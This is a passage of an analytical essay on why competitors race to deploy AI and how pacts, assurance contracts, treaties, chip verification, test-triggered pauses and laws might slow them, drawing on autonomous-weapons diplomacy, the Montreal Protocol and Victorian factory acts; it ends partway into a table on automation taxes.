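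The argument about adversaries concerns military power or national growth, so it supports relaxing a state law only if that law slows work that contributes to either. A rule requiring employers to explain why software rejected an applicant, for example, would probably do little to weaken the military.

### How faster weapons remove human decisions

Suppose a warship detects a missile 30 kilometers away and needs 10 seconds to destroy it with an interceptor. If the missile travels one kilometer per second, it will arrive in 30 seconds, so the crew has 20 seconds to decide whether to fire. If the missile is twice as fast, the crew has only five. A captain who insists on approving every shot may lose the ship, so navies already have defensive guns that can fire automatically.

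Large numbers of weapons also create pressure to automate. If an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each target, a force attacked by 60 drones in one minute needs ten operators. Jamming adds to the pressure because it cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones with software that can guide them through the last part of an attack after the link fails.

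Two rival states may automate their forces even if neither believes that machines make better decisions. One side's faster attacks give the other a reason to automate its defenses, and those defenses give the first side a reason to automate its attacks. Both may end up less safe. If two automated forces respond to each other within seconds, a faulty sensor could start a battle before any commander understands what is happening.

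However, armies also have selfish reasons to keep people involved. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. Preventing such mistakes protects an army's own pilots, whatever its enemy does.

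Speed is also a weaker reason to automate decisions that allow more time. A commander who spends two days planning an air strike loses little by having an officer check the list of targets. Keeping a human decision in missile defense can therefore put a state at a serious disadvantage against its military competitors, but the same is not true of every other use of force.

### Votes and talks on autonomous weapons

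The UN General Assembly has voted on non-binding resolutions about autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and large majorities have supported them. The vote counts in the table come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, United Nations records and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

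| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Countries against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, in committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

China abstained on the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025. The United States changed sides in 2025, when the resolution called on states to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states supported that year's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

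Votes are an imperfect guide to what governments are willing to do. In December 2025, the General Assembly also demanded that people keep control of nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although in 2022 all three had promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may accept a limit as their own policy but refuse to let other countries write it. A country with no advanced weapons program, on the other hand, gives up nothing by voting for a limit.

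Talks that could produce a treaty on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already bans blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement. By September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban.

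The convention takes decisions by consensus, so one country can block them. At the November 2026 meeting, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the other countries kept talking informally to get around the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. A month earlier, the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. It had already punished Anthropic for refusing to allow lethal autonomous uses of its AI.

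On November 21, negotiators announced that the 128 member countries would "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons and that experts would report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted some parts to be binding and others optional. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had wanted firm rules but softened their positions in the final hours because, according to a Brazilian diplomat, they feared leaving with nothing.

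Russia has long argued that Geneva is the right place to discuss autonomous weapons. When it voted against the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the resolution's goal "unacceptable". Russia then used the consensus rule to stop formal negotiations in Geneva as well. China takes a less direct approach. In 2022 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that nobody can switch off and that kill indiscriminately, a ban so narrow that it would allow most of the weapons armies are developing.

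The military powers may be trapped in an arms race, but their conduct does not prove it. A trapped government would want a binding treaty if its rivals signed too, yet the United States and Russia resisted even starting negotiations. Perhaps each expects to gain from autonomous weapons or thinks it could never catch the other cheating. The more than 160 countries that support the resolutions could sign a treaty without the United States and Russia, but that would not relieve the pressure on an army that expects to fight a country outside the treaty.

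### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US government has given mixed signals about AI risk but has consistently opposed falling behind China. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Trump later moved from calling the danger a hoax to accepting some guardrails. Even then, he told foreign leaders on November 19 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

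China's leaders speak more readily about the danger. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries and compared AI to a car that nobody should drive fast without reliable brakes. His comparison is an argument for safeguards that would allow faster development, not for slowing down. A safety framework that Chinese authorities published in September 2025 lists loss of control over AI among the risks. But the month before, the government had set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

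The American and Chinese governments talked about AI several times in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who valued the talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. Because Washington can use the talks this way, Beijing has a reason to reveal little.

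By September, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

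*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Trump and President Xi Jinping then met for two days in Washington but signed no formal agreement on AI. The two countries agreed, however, to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about it, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

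A channel like this could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But neither country has to slow down to take part, so participation is little evidence of whether either would accept a limit on its own progress.

### How far apart the two countries are

American companies have far more computing power for AI than Chinese ones. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) reached this figure by counting the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could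 use, then using Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

Horinger was running an estimated 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the high end, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

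The gap extends beyond these two sites. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that all the chips Huawei produces will provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. US export controls keep Huawei from buying the best manufacturing equipment and much of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips will be further ahead in other ways. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its chips would provide only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

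Other measures make the gap look smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that data centers of all kinds have a capacity of 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 gigawatts in China. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. The gap is smallest in model quality, with the best Chinese models only months behind the best American ones despite China's shortage of chips.

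Chinese models may have narrowed the gap with American ones partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

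American policy also affects the size of the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A government that refused to slow down for fear of China but sold it those chips would be giving up part of its lead for money rather than for safety.

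### What slowing would do to the American lead

Suppose American companies reach each level of capability six months before Chinese companies do. If the Americans work at half speed for a year while China keeps its pace, they lose the whole lead. If they start 18 months ahead, they can do the same and still be a year ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win the race, made a similar point in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the country could give up part of a comfortable lead to make AI safe, but would have no room for caution if it were only a month or two ahead.

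The American lead would shrink more slowly during a slowdown if Chinese companies depend on distillation, because they would have weaker American models to learn from. More computing power would also help American companies catch up after a slowdown, especially if AI does most of the research and more chips mean more AI researchers. But AI-driven research could also make a short delay more harmful. If each new model speeds up work on the next, a country that passes its rival by a few weeks may soon be far ahead.

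The most serious argument against slowing is that an authoritarian government might take a lead that nobody could reverse. If AI could replace its soldiers and police, such a government might no longer have to fear a revolt. If AI also gave it a large military advantage, it could coerce democracies. Amodei shares this concern, although he wants to slow down. He wrote in September that refusing to build AI could put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and he wanted a pace that would preserve the American lead.

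Whether this argument outweighs the case for slowing depends on how much slowing would change each danger. Suppose slowing would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and that domination by an authoritarian rival would be half as bad as a catastrophe. Slowing is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of such domination by less than 10 points. A country with a two-year lead might easily meet that condition, while one with a two-month lead might not. For someone who thinks domination would be as bad as a catastrophe, the limit is 5 points.

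The argument therefore supports going fast enough to keep a lead, but not as fast as possible. It also supports protecting models from theft, since a lead helps little if the rival can steal them. It gives no reason to automate call centers or stop training accountants, unless doing so makes the country much stronger.

Chinese officials who believe that the United States would use superior AI to dominate China have the same reason not to slow down, and more reason to hurry because they are behind. They would also have little reason to accept an agreement that slowed both countries equally, since it would keep China in second place. An agreement that let China catch up first might suit them better, but the United States would lose the lead that lets it slow down without being overtaken.

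## Agreements that competitors could keep

Getting enough competitors to join an agreement to slow down is difficult, and so is getting those who join to keep it. A national law can compel companies to do both, but countries have no government above them, and companies may want to act before a law exists. In those cases, they depend on arrangements that require their consent, such as conditional promises, contracts that take effect only after a minimum number of signatures, and treaties.

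### Promises that depend on other promises

A conditional commitment is a promise to restrain oneself if named others verifiably do the same. Anthropic's offer of June 2026 came close to one. In the earlier assurance game, each firm gets 3 if both slow, 2 if it automates and 1 if it slows alone. A firm that promises to slow only if its rival does cannot end up with 1, so it risks nothing by promising. Once both have slowed, neither gains by automating again, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 2.

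If each firm promises to slow automation after the other has slowed, both will wait. Each should instead promise to slow on a certain date if the other has made the same promise by then.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition still protects a firm from slowing alone, but it doesn't stop the firm from cheating once its rival has slowed. To prevent cheating, the firms need a court that will enforce the promise, or rivals who will notice a breach and retaliate.

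*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes several conditional offers that European governments made on climate change. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy if the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. In 1997 Europe offered to cut its emissions by 15% if the same countries did so. They refused again, and Europe settled for 8%. In 2007 the European Union promised a cut of 20% whatever others did, and 30% if other industrialized countries matched it. Barrett doubted that the larger offer would change what those countries did.

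Countries may refuse such an offer because they hope to free-ride or because they think the measure is not worth its cost even if everyone adopts it.

### Contracts that bind only once enough have signed

An assurance contract combines conditional promises in one document that takes effect only if enough people sign. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that must build a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. If the dike holds, a resident who helped build it gets 900, and one who stayed at home gets 950, because the dike protects him too. If too few people help, the dike fails and each helper loses 100 in wasted effort.

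Suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. This removes the risk of wasted effort, but a resident who expects enough others to come still prefers staying at home and getting 950 to working and getting 900. If the mayor instead says that work will start only if everyone signs up, a resident who refuses gets no dike, so the choice is between 900 and nothing. The residents are now in an assurance game, but the agreement can still fail. If signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, a resident who expects one neighbor to refuse will not sign.

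Tabarrok's variant, the dominant assurance contract, pays the people who signed if the contract fails. In the layoffs model, each of the seven firms gains 0.016 per task when all of them automate freely and 0.061 when all of them stop at 35%. Suppose a sponsor offers a contract that limits every firm to 35% but takes effect only if all seven sign. If any firm refuses, the sponsor pays each signer 0.005. If all the others sign, a firm gets 0.061 by signing and 0.016 by refusing. If another firm refuses, signing still gets it 0.021 instead of 0.016. Signing is better either way, so all seven sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

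Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts led groups to provide more public goods. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok writes that the contracts also worked in the experiments he ran with Cason and Zubrickas.

However, if one of the seven firms expects to win the race to automate, it will refuse to sign, and the sponsor will owe money to the other six. A sponsor who does not know how much each person values the result cannot safely require everyone to sign. In one of Tabarrok's examples with a large group, the most profitable contract requires half of the group to sign and succeeds only half the time. The essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions, because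 it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum.

A contract that everyone signs still needs somebody to enforce it. A firm that signs and then secretly automates 65% of its tasks, while the other six keep to 35%, gains 0.106 instead of 0.061. The contract makes signing the best choice, but without enforcement the firms again face a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to comply.

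### Why members leave a large coalition

Suppose that a court will enforce the pact on its members, but that any firm may stay out or leave. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a coalition of *M* firms chooses the level of automation that maximizes its members' combined profit, while the remaining firms each look after themselves. The members together bear *M*/*N* of the sales lost to each automated task, so each of them automates the share

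*a* = (*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k*.

For the seven firms, this is 70% minus 5 percentage points for every member. The outsiders go on automating 65%.

| Members of the pact | Share each member automates | Each member's gain per task | Each outsider's gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.016 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.036 | 0.066 |
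| 6 | 40% | 0.048 | 0.091 |
| 7 | 35% | 0.061 | – |

Outsiders always do better than the pact's members, because they benefit from the members' restraint without sharing its cost. But leaving shrinks the pact, so a member gains by leaving only if its current gain is smaller than an outsider's gain when the pact has one member fewer. When all seven firms cooperate, each gains 0.061, but a firm that leaves while the other six adjust gains 0.091. In a pact of four, a member gains 0.028 and could get 0.031 by leaving. In a pact of three, it gets 0.021 either way, so three is the largest pact that no member would gain by leaving. Such a pact lowers average automation only from 65% to 61% and recovers about a quarter of what the seven firms lose by over-automating.

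The limit of three does not depend on the numbers in the example. A member of a coalition of *M* firms gains (*M* − 1)²/2 times a constant, (ℓ/*N*)²/*k*, compared with having no pact. If it leaves, it gains (*M* − 1)(*M* − 2) times the same constant. Leaving is therefore better whenever *M* is more than three, whatever the total number of firms, as long as the formula gives shares between 0 and 1. With 70 firms instead of seven, a pact of three would lower average automation by less than a twentieth of a percentage point.

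Barrett reached a similar conclusion about countries in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No outside authority can make a sovereign state keep a treaty, so its members need their own reasons to stay. In his models, such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. Barrett added in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when it would bring the largest gains. Only a heavy penalty will then deter free-riding, and heavy penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them too.

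A minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement lapses if it has too few members, could keep more firms in the agreement. Suppose a pact of six firms lapses as soon as one leaves. A member that leaves then gets 0.016, instead of the 0.066 it would get if the pact continued, so it prefers to stay and gain 0.048. But the other five would each gain 0.036 by continuing without the sixth firm and only 0.016 by letting the pact lapse. If the sixth firm expects them to renegotiate, it will leave. Barrett makes the same objection to the theory that countries which deal with one another repeatedly can sustain any agreement. Once three or more countries are free to renegotiate, they may be unable to sustain full cooperation.

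The clause also gives bargaining power to anyone whose signature the others need. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, could take effect only after a substantial number of countries had ratified it. Barrett writes that when the United States refused, Canada and Japan insisted on easier terms before they would ratify. More countries took part as a result, but the treaty did less. Canada's emissions in 2005 were still about 30% above its target.

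Negotiators can also ask for so little that everyone is willing to sign. Free-riding then means that every member does too little. The accord that President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, resembles this kind of agreement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), it is voluntary and includes independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access. A company can accept both without slowing its AI development.

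Firms can also bargain with their own workers. If workers at all seven firms won severance pay of 0.2 for each displaced worker, the firms would automate 46% of their tasks instead of 65%. Falk and Tsoukalas point out that this reduces over-automation but doesn't eliminate it, because most of the remaining loss falls on the owners of rival firms, who take no part in the bargaining.

### How the Montreal Protocol kept countries in

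The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Under Article 16, it could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. No country therefore had to act until the countries that used most of these chemicals had also committed to limits.

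The members also agreed to ban trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and Barrett credits this threat with keeping countries in. A country outside could not sell CFCs to members or buy theirs, so staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. Protecting the ozone layer was still a prisoner's dilemma, but joining the treaty became more like an assurance game, in which each country wanted to be a member if enough others were.

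Trade restrictions often hurt the countries that impose them, which makes a threat to impose them hard to believe. But members of this treaty feared that production would move to countries outside it, so blocking trade with those countries also protected the members' own industries, and this made the threat credible. When Russia later signaled that it might not comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and that was enough to get Russia to comply.

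A threat that works does not have to be carried out. In Barrett's example, the World Trade Organization found that American tariffs on imported steel broke its rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American products, such as citrus fruit from Florida, which President George W. Bush needed to win in 2004. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

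Richer members of the Montreal Protocol also paid poorer members' costs of complying. Some poor countries had little interest in protecting the ozone layer, and Barrett argues that it would have been unfair to threaten them without helping them. But someone then had to make sure that the rich countries paid. Complying cost everyone less because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, so people did not have to give up their refrigerators.

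### Which of these conditions hold for AI

A treaty on training the most capable AI models would need only a few members at first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted one in which a coalition led by the United States and China restricts the scale of training and bans dangerous research, while people keep access to today's safe applications. A participation clause could require both countries to join before the treaty takes effect, but each could then demand concessions, as Canada and Japan did over the Kyoto Protocol.

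A treaty could restrict trade in advanced chips, as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Another, TSMC, manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. If the countries that host these companies joined a treaty, they could refuse to supply anyone outside it.

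That threat would be strong against most countries but weaker against China, because the United States already keeps China from buying the best chips and manufacturing equipment. The United States could instead offer to sell China more chips in return for joining, much as the Montreal Protocol's richer members offered aid, but those chips would also help China catch up if the treaty collapsed.

The lack of a full substitute is a bigger problem. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a country that gives up more capable AI also gives up whatever only that AI could do. Existing models would meet many needs, but they wouldn't reassure a general who feared that an enemy was secretly building a better one.

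An agreement to limit the automation of ordinary jobs meets even fewer of the conditions. Thousands of employers would have to take part, and trade restrictions would have to apply to goods and services produced with too much AI. Barrett describes a similar difficulty with climate treaties, since factories can release very different amounts of carbon making identical products. A customs officer cannot tell whether a trainee or an AI model prepared a set of accounts. The obvious substitute for AI in accounting is a human accountant, but firms use AI to save on accountants' wages.

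### What inspectors can see

Experts told Fortune in July 2026 that AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind them all at once, with a way to verify that everyone had slowed. For agreements that control AI chips, Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: monitoring the chips that members have declared, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

Inspectors can watch declared chips with cameras, measure the electricity and data that flow into a building, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, they can cut the power. New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them.

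Hidden chips are the hardest to deal with. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Whether a hidden facility matters depends on its size and on how much training the treaty allows. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a certain number of calculations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the loosest. The table shows how long a facility would need to reach each limit if every chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, a reasonable rate for an Nvidia H100.

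| Facility, in H100 equivalents | What it looks like from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually find | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | A 12-meter container | 10 months | 790 years |

Inspectors could probably enforce the loosest limit unless a developer hid a large facility. They could not reliably enforce the strictest limit, because computers in a building that looks like a hotel from above could reach it in a month. Any limit would also have to fall over time, since better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing.

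Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, and one at the top of that range could reach even the loosest limit in less than ten months. But their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

Methods for checking what declared chips do were still at an early stage in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system, built for one rack of Nvidia chips, that checks computations by repeating them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of how a declared cluster has used its computing power, but does not address undeclared chips. In November, a group that included American and Chinese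 researchers reviewed approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) concluded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Governments could therefore start counting chips and large data centers before they could prove what every chip had been doing.

Research is harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 equivalents for about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody could reliably find every cluster that small. However, researchers often need far more computing power to learn whether an idea works in a large model. A pact that covered only large training runs would not restrict most of this research.

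Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, some not yet ready for use. One is to pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Another is to station auditors inside AI companies, as American regulators have kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could also screen a company's code for forbidden research without showing the company's secrets to human inspectors.

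An ordinary firm's rate of automation is even harder for an outsider to see. Suppose Ana and Ben, the rival accountants, agree that people will do at least half of their work. Ben can rent AI over the internet, so he needs no building that might raise suspicion. He can keep a trainee on the payroll to approve whatever the AI produces, and if his staff shrinks, he can say he lost clients. Falk and Tsoukalas consider this difficulty of monitoring one of the main reasons rivals cannot write a binding contract about automation. A tax authority could monitor firms better, because it can demand payroll records and audit what they buy.

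Discovering a breach late matters more here than in many other agreements, because once Ben has dismissed his staff and paid to install AI, Ana's retaliation is unlikely to make him reverse course. They might do better to agree on something they can count. Each could promise to take on five trainees a year and let an auditor check how many hours the trainees spend preparing accounts themselves. This would protect the supply of experienced accountants without requiring anyone to measure automation.

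### A pause that a failed test would trigger

A failed test triggers the coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett propose for frontier AI companies, so no company has to guess when its rivals will slow. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops work on it, and the others are notified and stop developing similar models. In Felstead's account, work then turns to investigating the capability and making it safe, until the agreed safety thresholds are met.

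If OpenAI and Anthropic had both belonged to such a scheme in August 2026, and the warning signs in OpenAI's Astra had counted as a failure, Anthropic would have had to stop work on any similar model, even though it saw no need to slow down. The companies would probably have argued about which models were similar. They could have avoided some of that argument by agreeing in advance, for example, that the pause would cover every model trained with at least half as much computing power as the failed model.

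A company that must stop alone after failing a test has good reason to make the test easy. If its rivals must stop too, it loses less by failing honestly. But a company far behind might want to fail, because the pause would hold back the leaders while it caught up on work the pause did not cover. An independent auditor who gave every company the same tests would make both kinds of manipulation harder and also lower the antitrust risk.

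A fixed test score also gives the companies a clear limit. In the experiments on shared disasters, people cooperated much better when they knew where the threshold was. The companies can know exactly which score requires them to stop, even though nobody knows exactly which score marks the start of real danger. They still need to verify that everyone has stopped, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would gain by continuing in secret.

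The scheme is much less suited to gradual harm. If accounting firms stop training beginners, for example, no single model will have failed a test. A profession could choose its own trigger, such as a 20% fall in the number of people who qualify each year. But accountants take several years to qualify, so the number would fall only after firms had spent several years hiring too few trainees.

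## Rules and taxes that bind every competitor

A law or tax applies even to competitors who would refuse a pact or leave one. In the layoffs model, pacts of more than three firms fail because each member does better by leaving. A law that held all seven firms to 35% automation would give each the full gain of 0.061 per task, and no firm could profit by staying out.

### The potters who asked for a law

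In 1862 about 180 potteries in North Staffordshire employed some 4,500 children under 13, according to the local history page *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*. Many started at eight and worked 11 or 12 hours a day. Some carried newly molded clay into drying rooms that often reached 120 or 130 degrees Fahrenheit.

Twenty-six firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, sent the government a petition deploring the evils of child labor. They wrote that they could not end these evils "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" and that "some legislative enactment is wanted". Marx cited the petition in *Capital Volume One* as evidence that competition kept employers from shortening children's hours voluntarily.

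The firms gave a slightly different reason, which Marx left out of his quotation. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, the minister H. A. Bruce told the House of Commons that the firms expected only some employers to accept an agreement. Those who refused may have feared their competitors, but they may also have seen nothing wrong with the work. Marx dated the memorial to early 1863, but the firms probably wrote it before the Children's Employment Commission began work in 1862, because Bruce said it asked for a commission of inquiry.

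Samuel Scriven had inspected 173 potteries for an earlier inquiry in 1840 and 1841, but Parliament left potteries out of the laws that followed. The new commission's first report reached the Home Secretary in June 1863. Hansard records that Bruce said in July that the government did not intend to legislate. He introduced a bill in March 1864, and Parliament passed it that year, about a year after the commission's report and 23 years after Scriven's. The bill gave employers another 30 months before they had to stop employing 12-year-olds full time.

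By then the employers were resisting the bill's main provision, which would have children from the age of eight split their time between work and school. They said they could not find enough children to work in shifts. Bruce replied that potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle had already replaced some of the children with machines. The employers wanted a ban on hiring anyone under ten, and many preferred the rules for mines, which allowed full-time work from that age. Those terms would have been better than the bill for eight-year-olds but worse for eleven-year-olds. The employers had agreed that they needed a law and then fought over what it should say, much as the AI companies did in 2026.

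Marx also describes a voluntary agreement among mill owners in Blackburn, who decided in 1871 to work shorter hours for a fixed period because cotton had become expensive. The wealthier firms took advantage of the fall in output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to contribute money.

### What a common floor needs

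In the 1864 debate, the politician Charles Adderley called the Factory Act "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad". A pottery that replaced its youngest workers with older ones would have to pay higher wages. It would lose orders if it did this alone, but not if the law made every pottery do the same.

If competitors can ignore the law, those who obey it are again at a disadvantage. *Key dates in the Sociological history and development of Great Britain* lists acts of 1788 and 1834 to protect the boys who climbed chimneys to clean them, neither with any real means of enforcement. An act of 1840 banned climbing by anyone under 21. In 1863, the Earl of Shaftesbury told the House of Lords that about 2,000 boys were still climbing, some as young as five. According to Hansard, he blamed magistrates who would not impose penalties and property owners who insisted on boys instead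 of machines. A master sweep who obeyed the law could therefore lose customers to one who broke it. In 1833, by contrast, Parliament had given inspectors the right to enter factories at any time, after employers evaded earlier acts.

A law can also move a harm to places it doesn't cover. The Mines Act of 1860 let boys of 10 and 11 work underground only if a schoolmaster certified that they could read and write. A school inspector in Northumberland found hardly any boys of that age in either the pits or the schools, because they had taken jobs the act didn't cover.

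### School bans on AI

Students compete too. One who writes her own essays may get lower grades than classmates who use AI. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts made the decision for their students. New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

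Many parents in the experiment by Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues wanted such a rule. But a district can't control what students do at home, and many scientists in the peer review experiment broke a similar ban. Teachers could avoid much of the problem by having students write graded work in class.

The bans also leave some competitors out. New York's ban stops before high school, when grades start to matter for college. Los Angeles's ban covers older students, but those students apply to the same colleges as students from districts that allow AI.

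### Charging imports for automation

Suppose a country taxes automation, and the tax adds $30 to the cost of preparing a set of accounts that used to sell for $100. A domestic firm now has to charge $130, while a foreign firm that pays no such tax can still charge $100. Customers buy abroad, and the country loses the jobs it was trying to protect. A border adjustment prevents this by charging the same $30 on imported accounts.

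The European Union has applied a border charge to carbon since January 2026. Importers of steel, cement and several other products must pay for the carbon released in making them, minus any carbon price the producers have already paid at home. This deduction gives other governments a reason to tax carbon themselves, because they then keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. A border charge on automation could spread automation taxes in the same way.

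Governments already tax imported services, even though work such as accounts doesn't pass through customs. When a European company buys services from abroad, it usually reports the purchase and pays the value-added tax itself. It could pay an automation charge in the same way. It would be harder to find out how the foreign firm did the work. When European importers lack reliable data on carbon emissions, officials use standard estimates. They could likewise assume that AI had prepared all imported accounts unless the seller proved otherwise, though that proof might be expensive for an honest seller with human staff.

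Exports pose another difficulty, because a domestic accounting firm still has to charge its foreign clients $130. If the government refunds the tax on exports, the firm can compete again, but it no longer has any reason to keep people on that work.

### What an automation tax would measure

The corrective tax in the layoffs model is a charge on each automated task. Tax offices cannot count such tasks, so they would have to tax something they can observe.

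| What the government taxes | Who would report or pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
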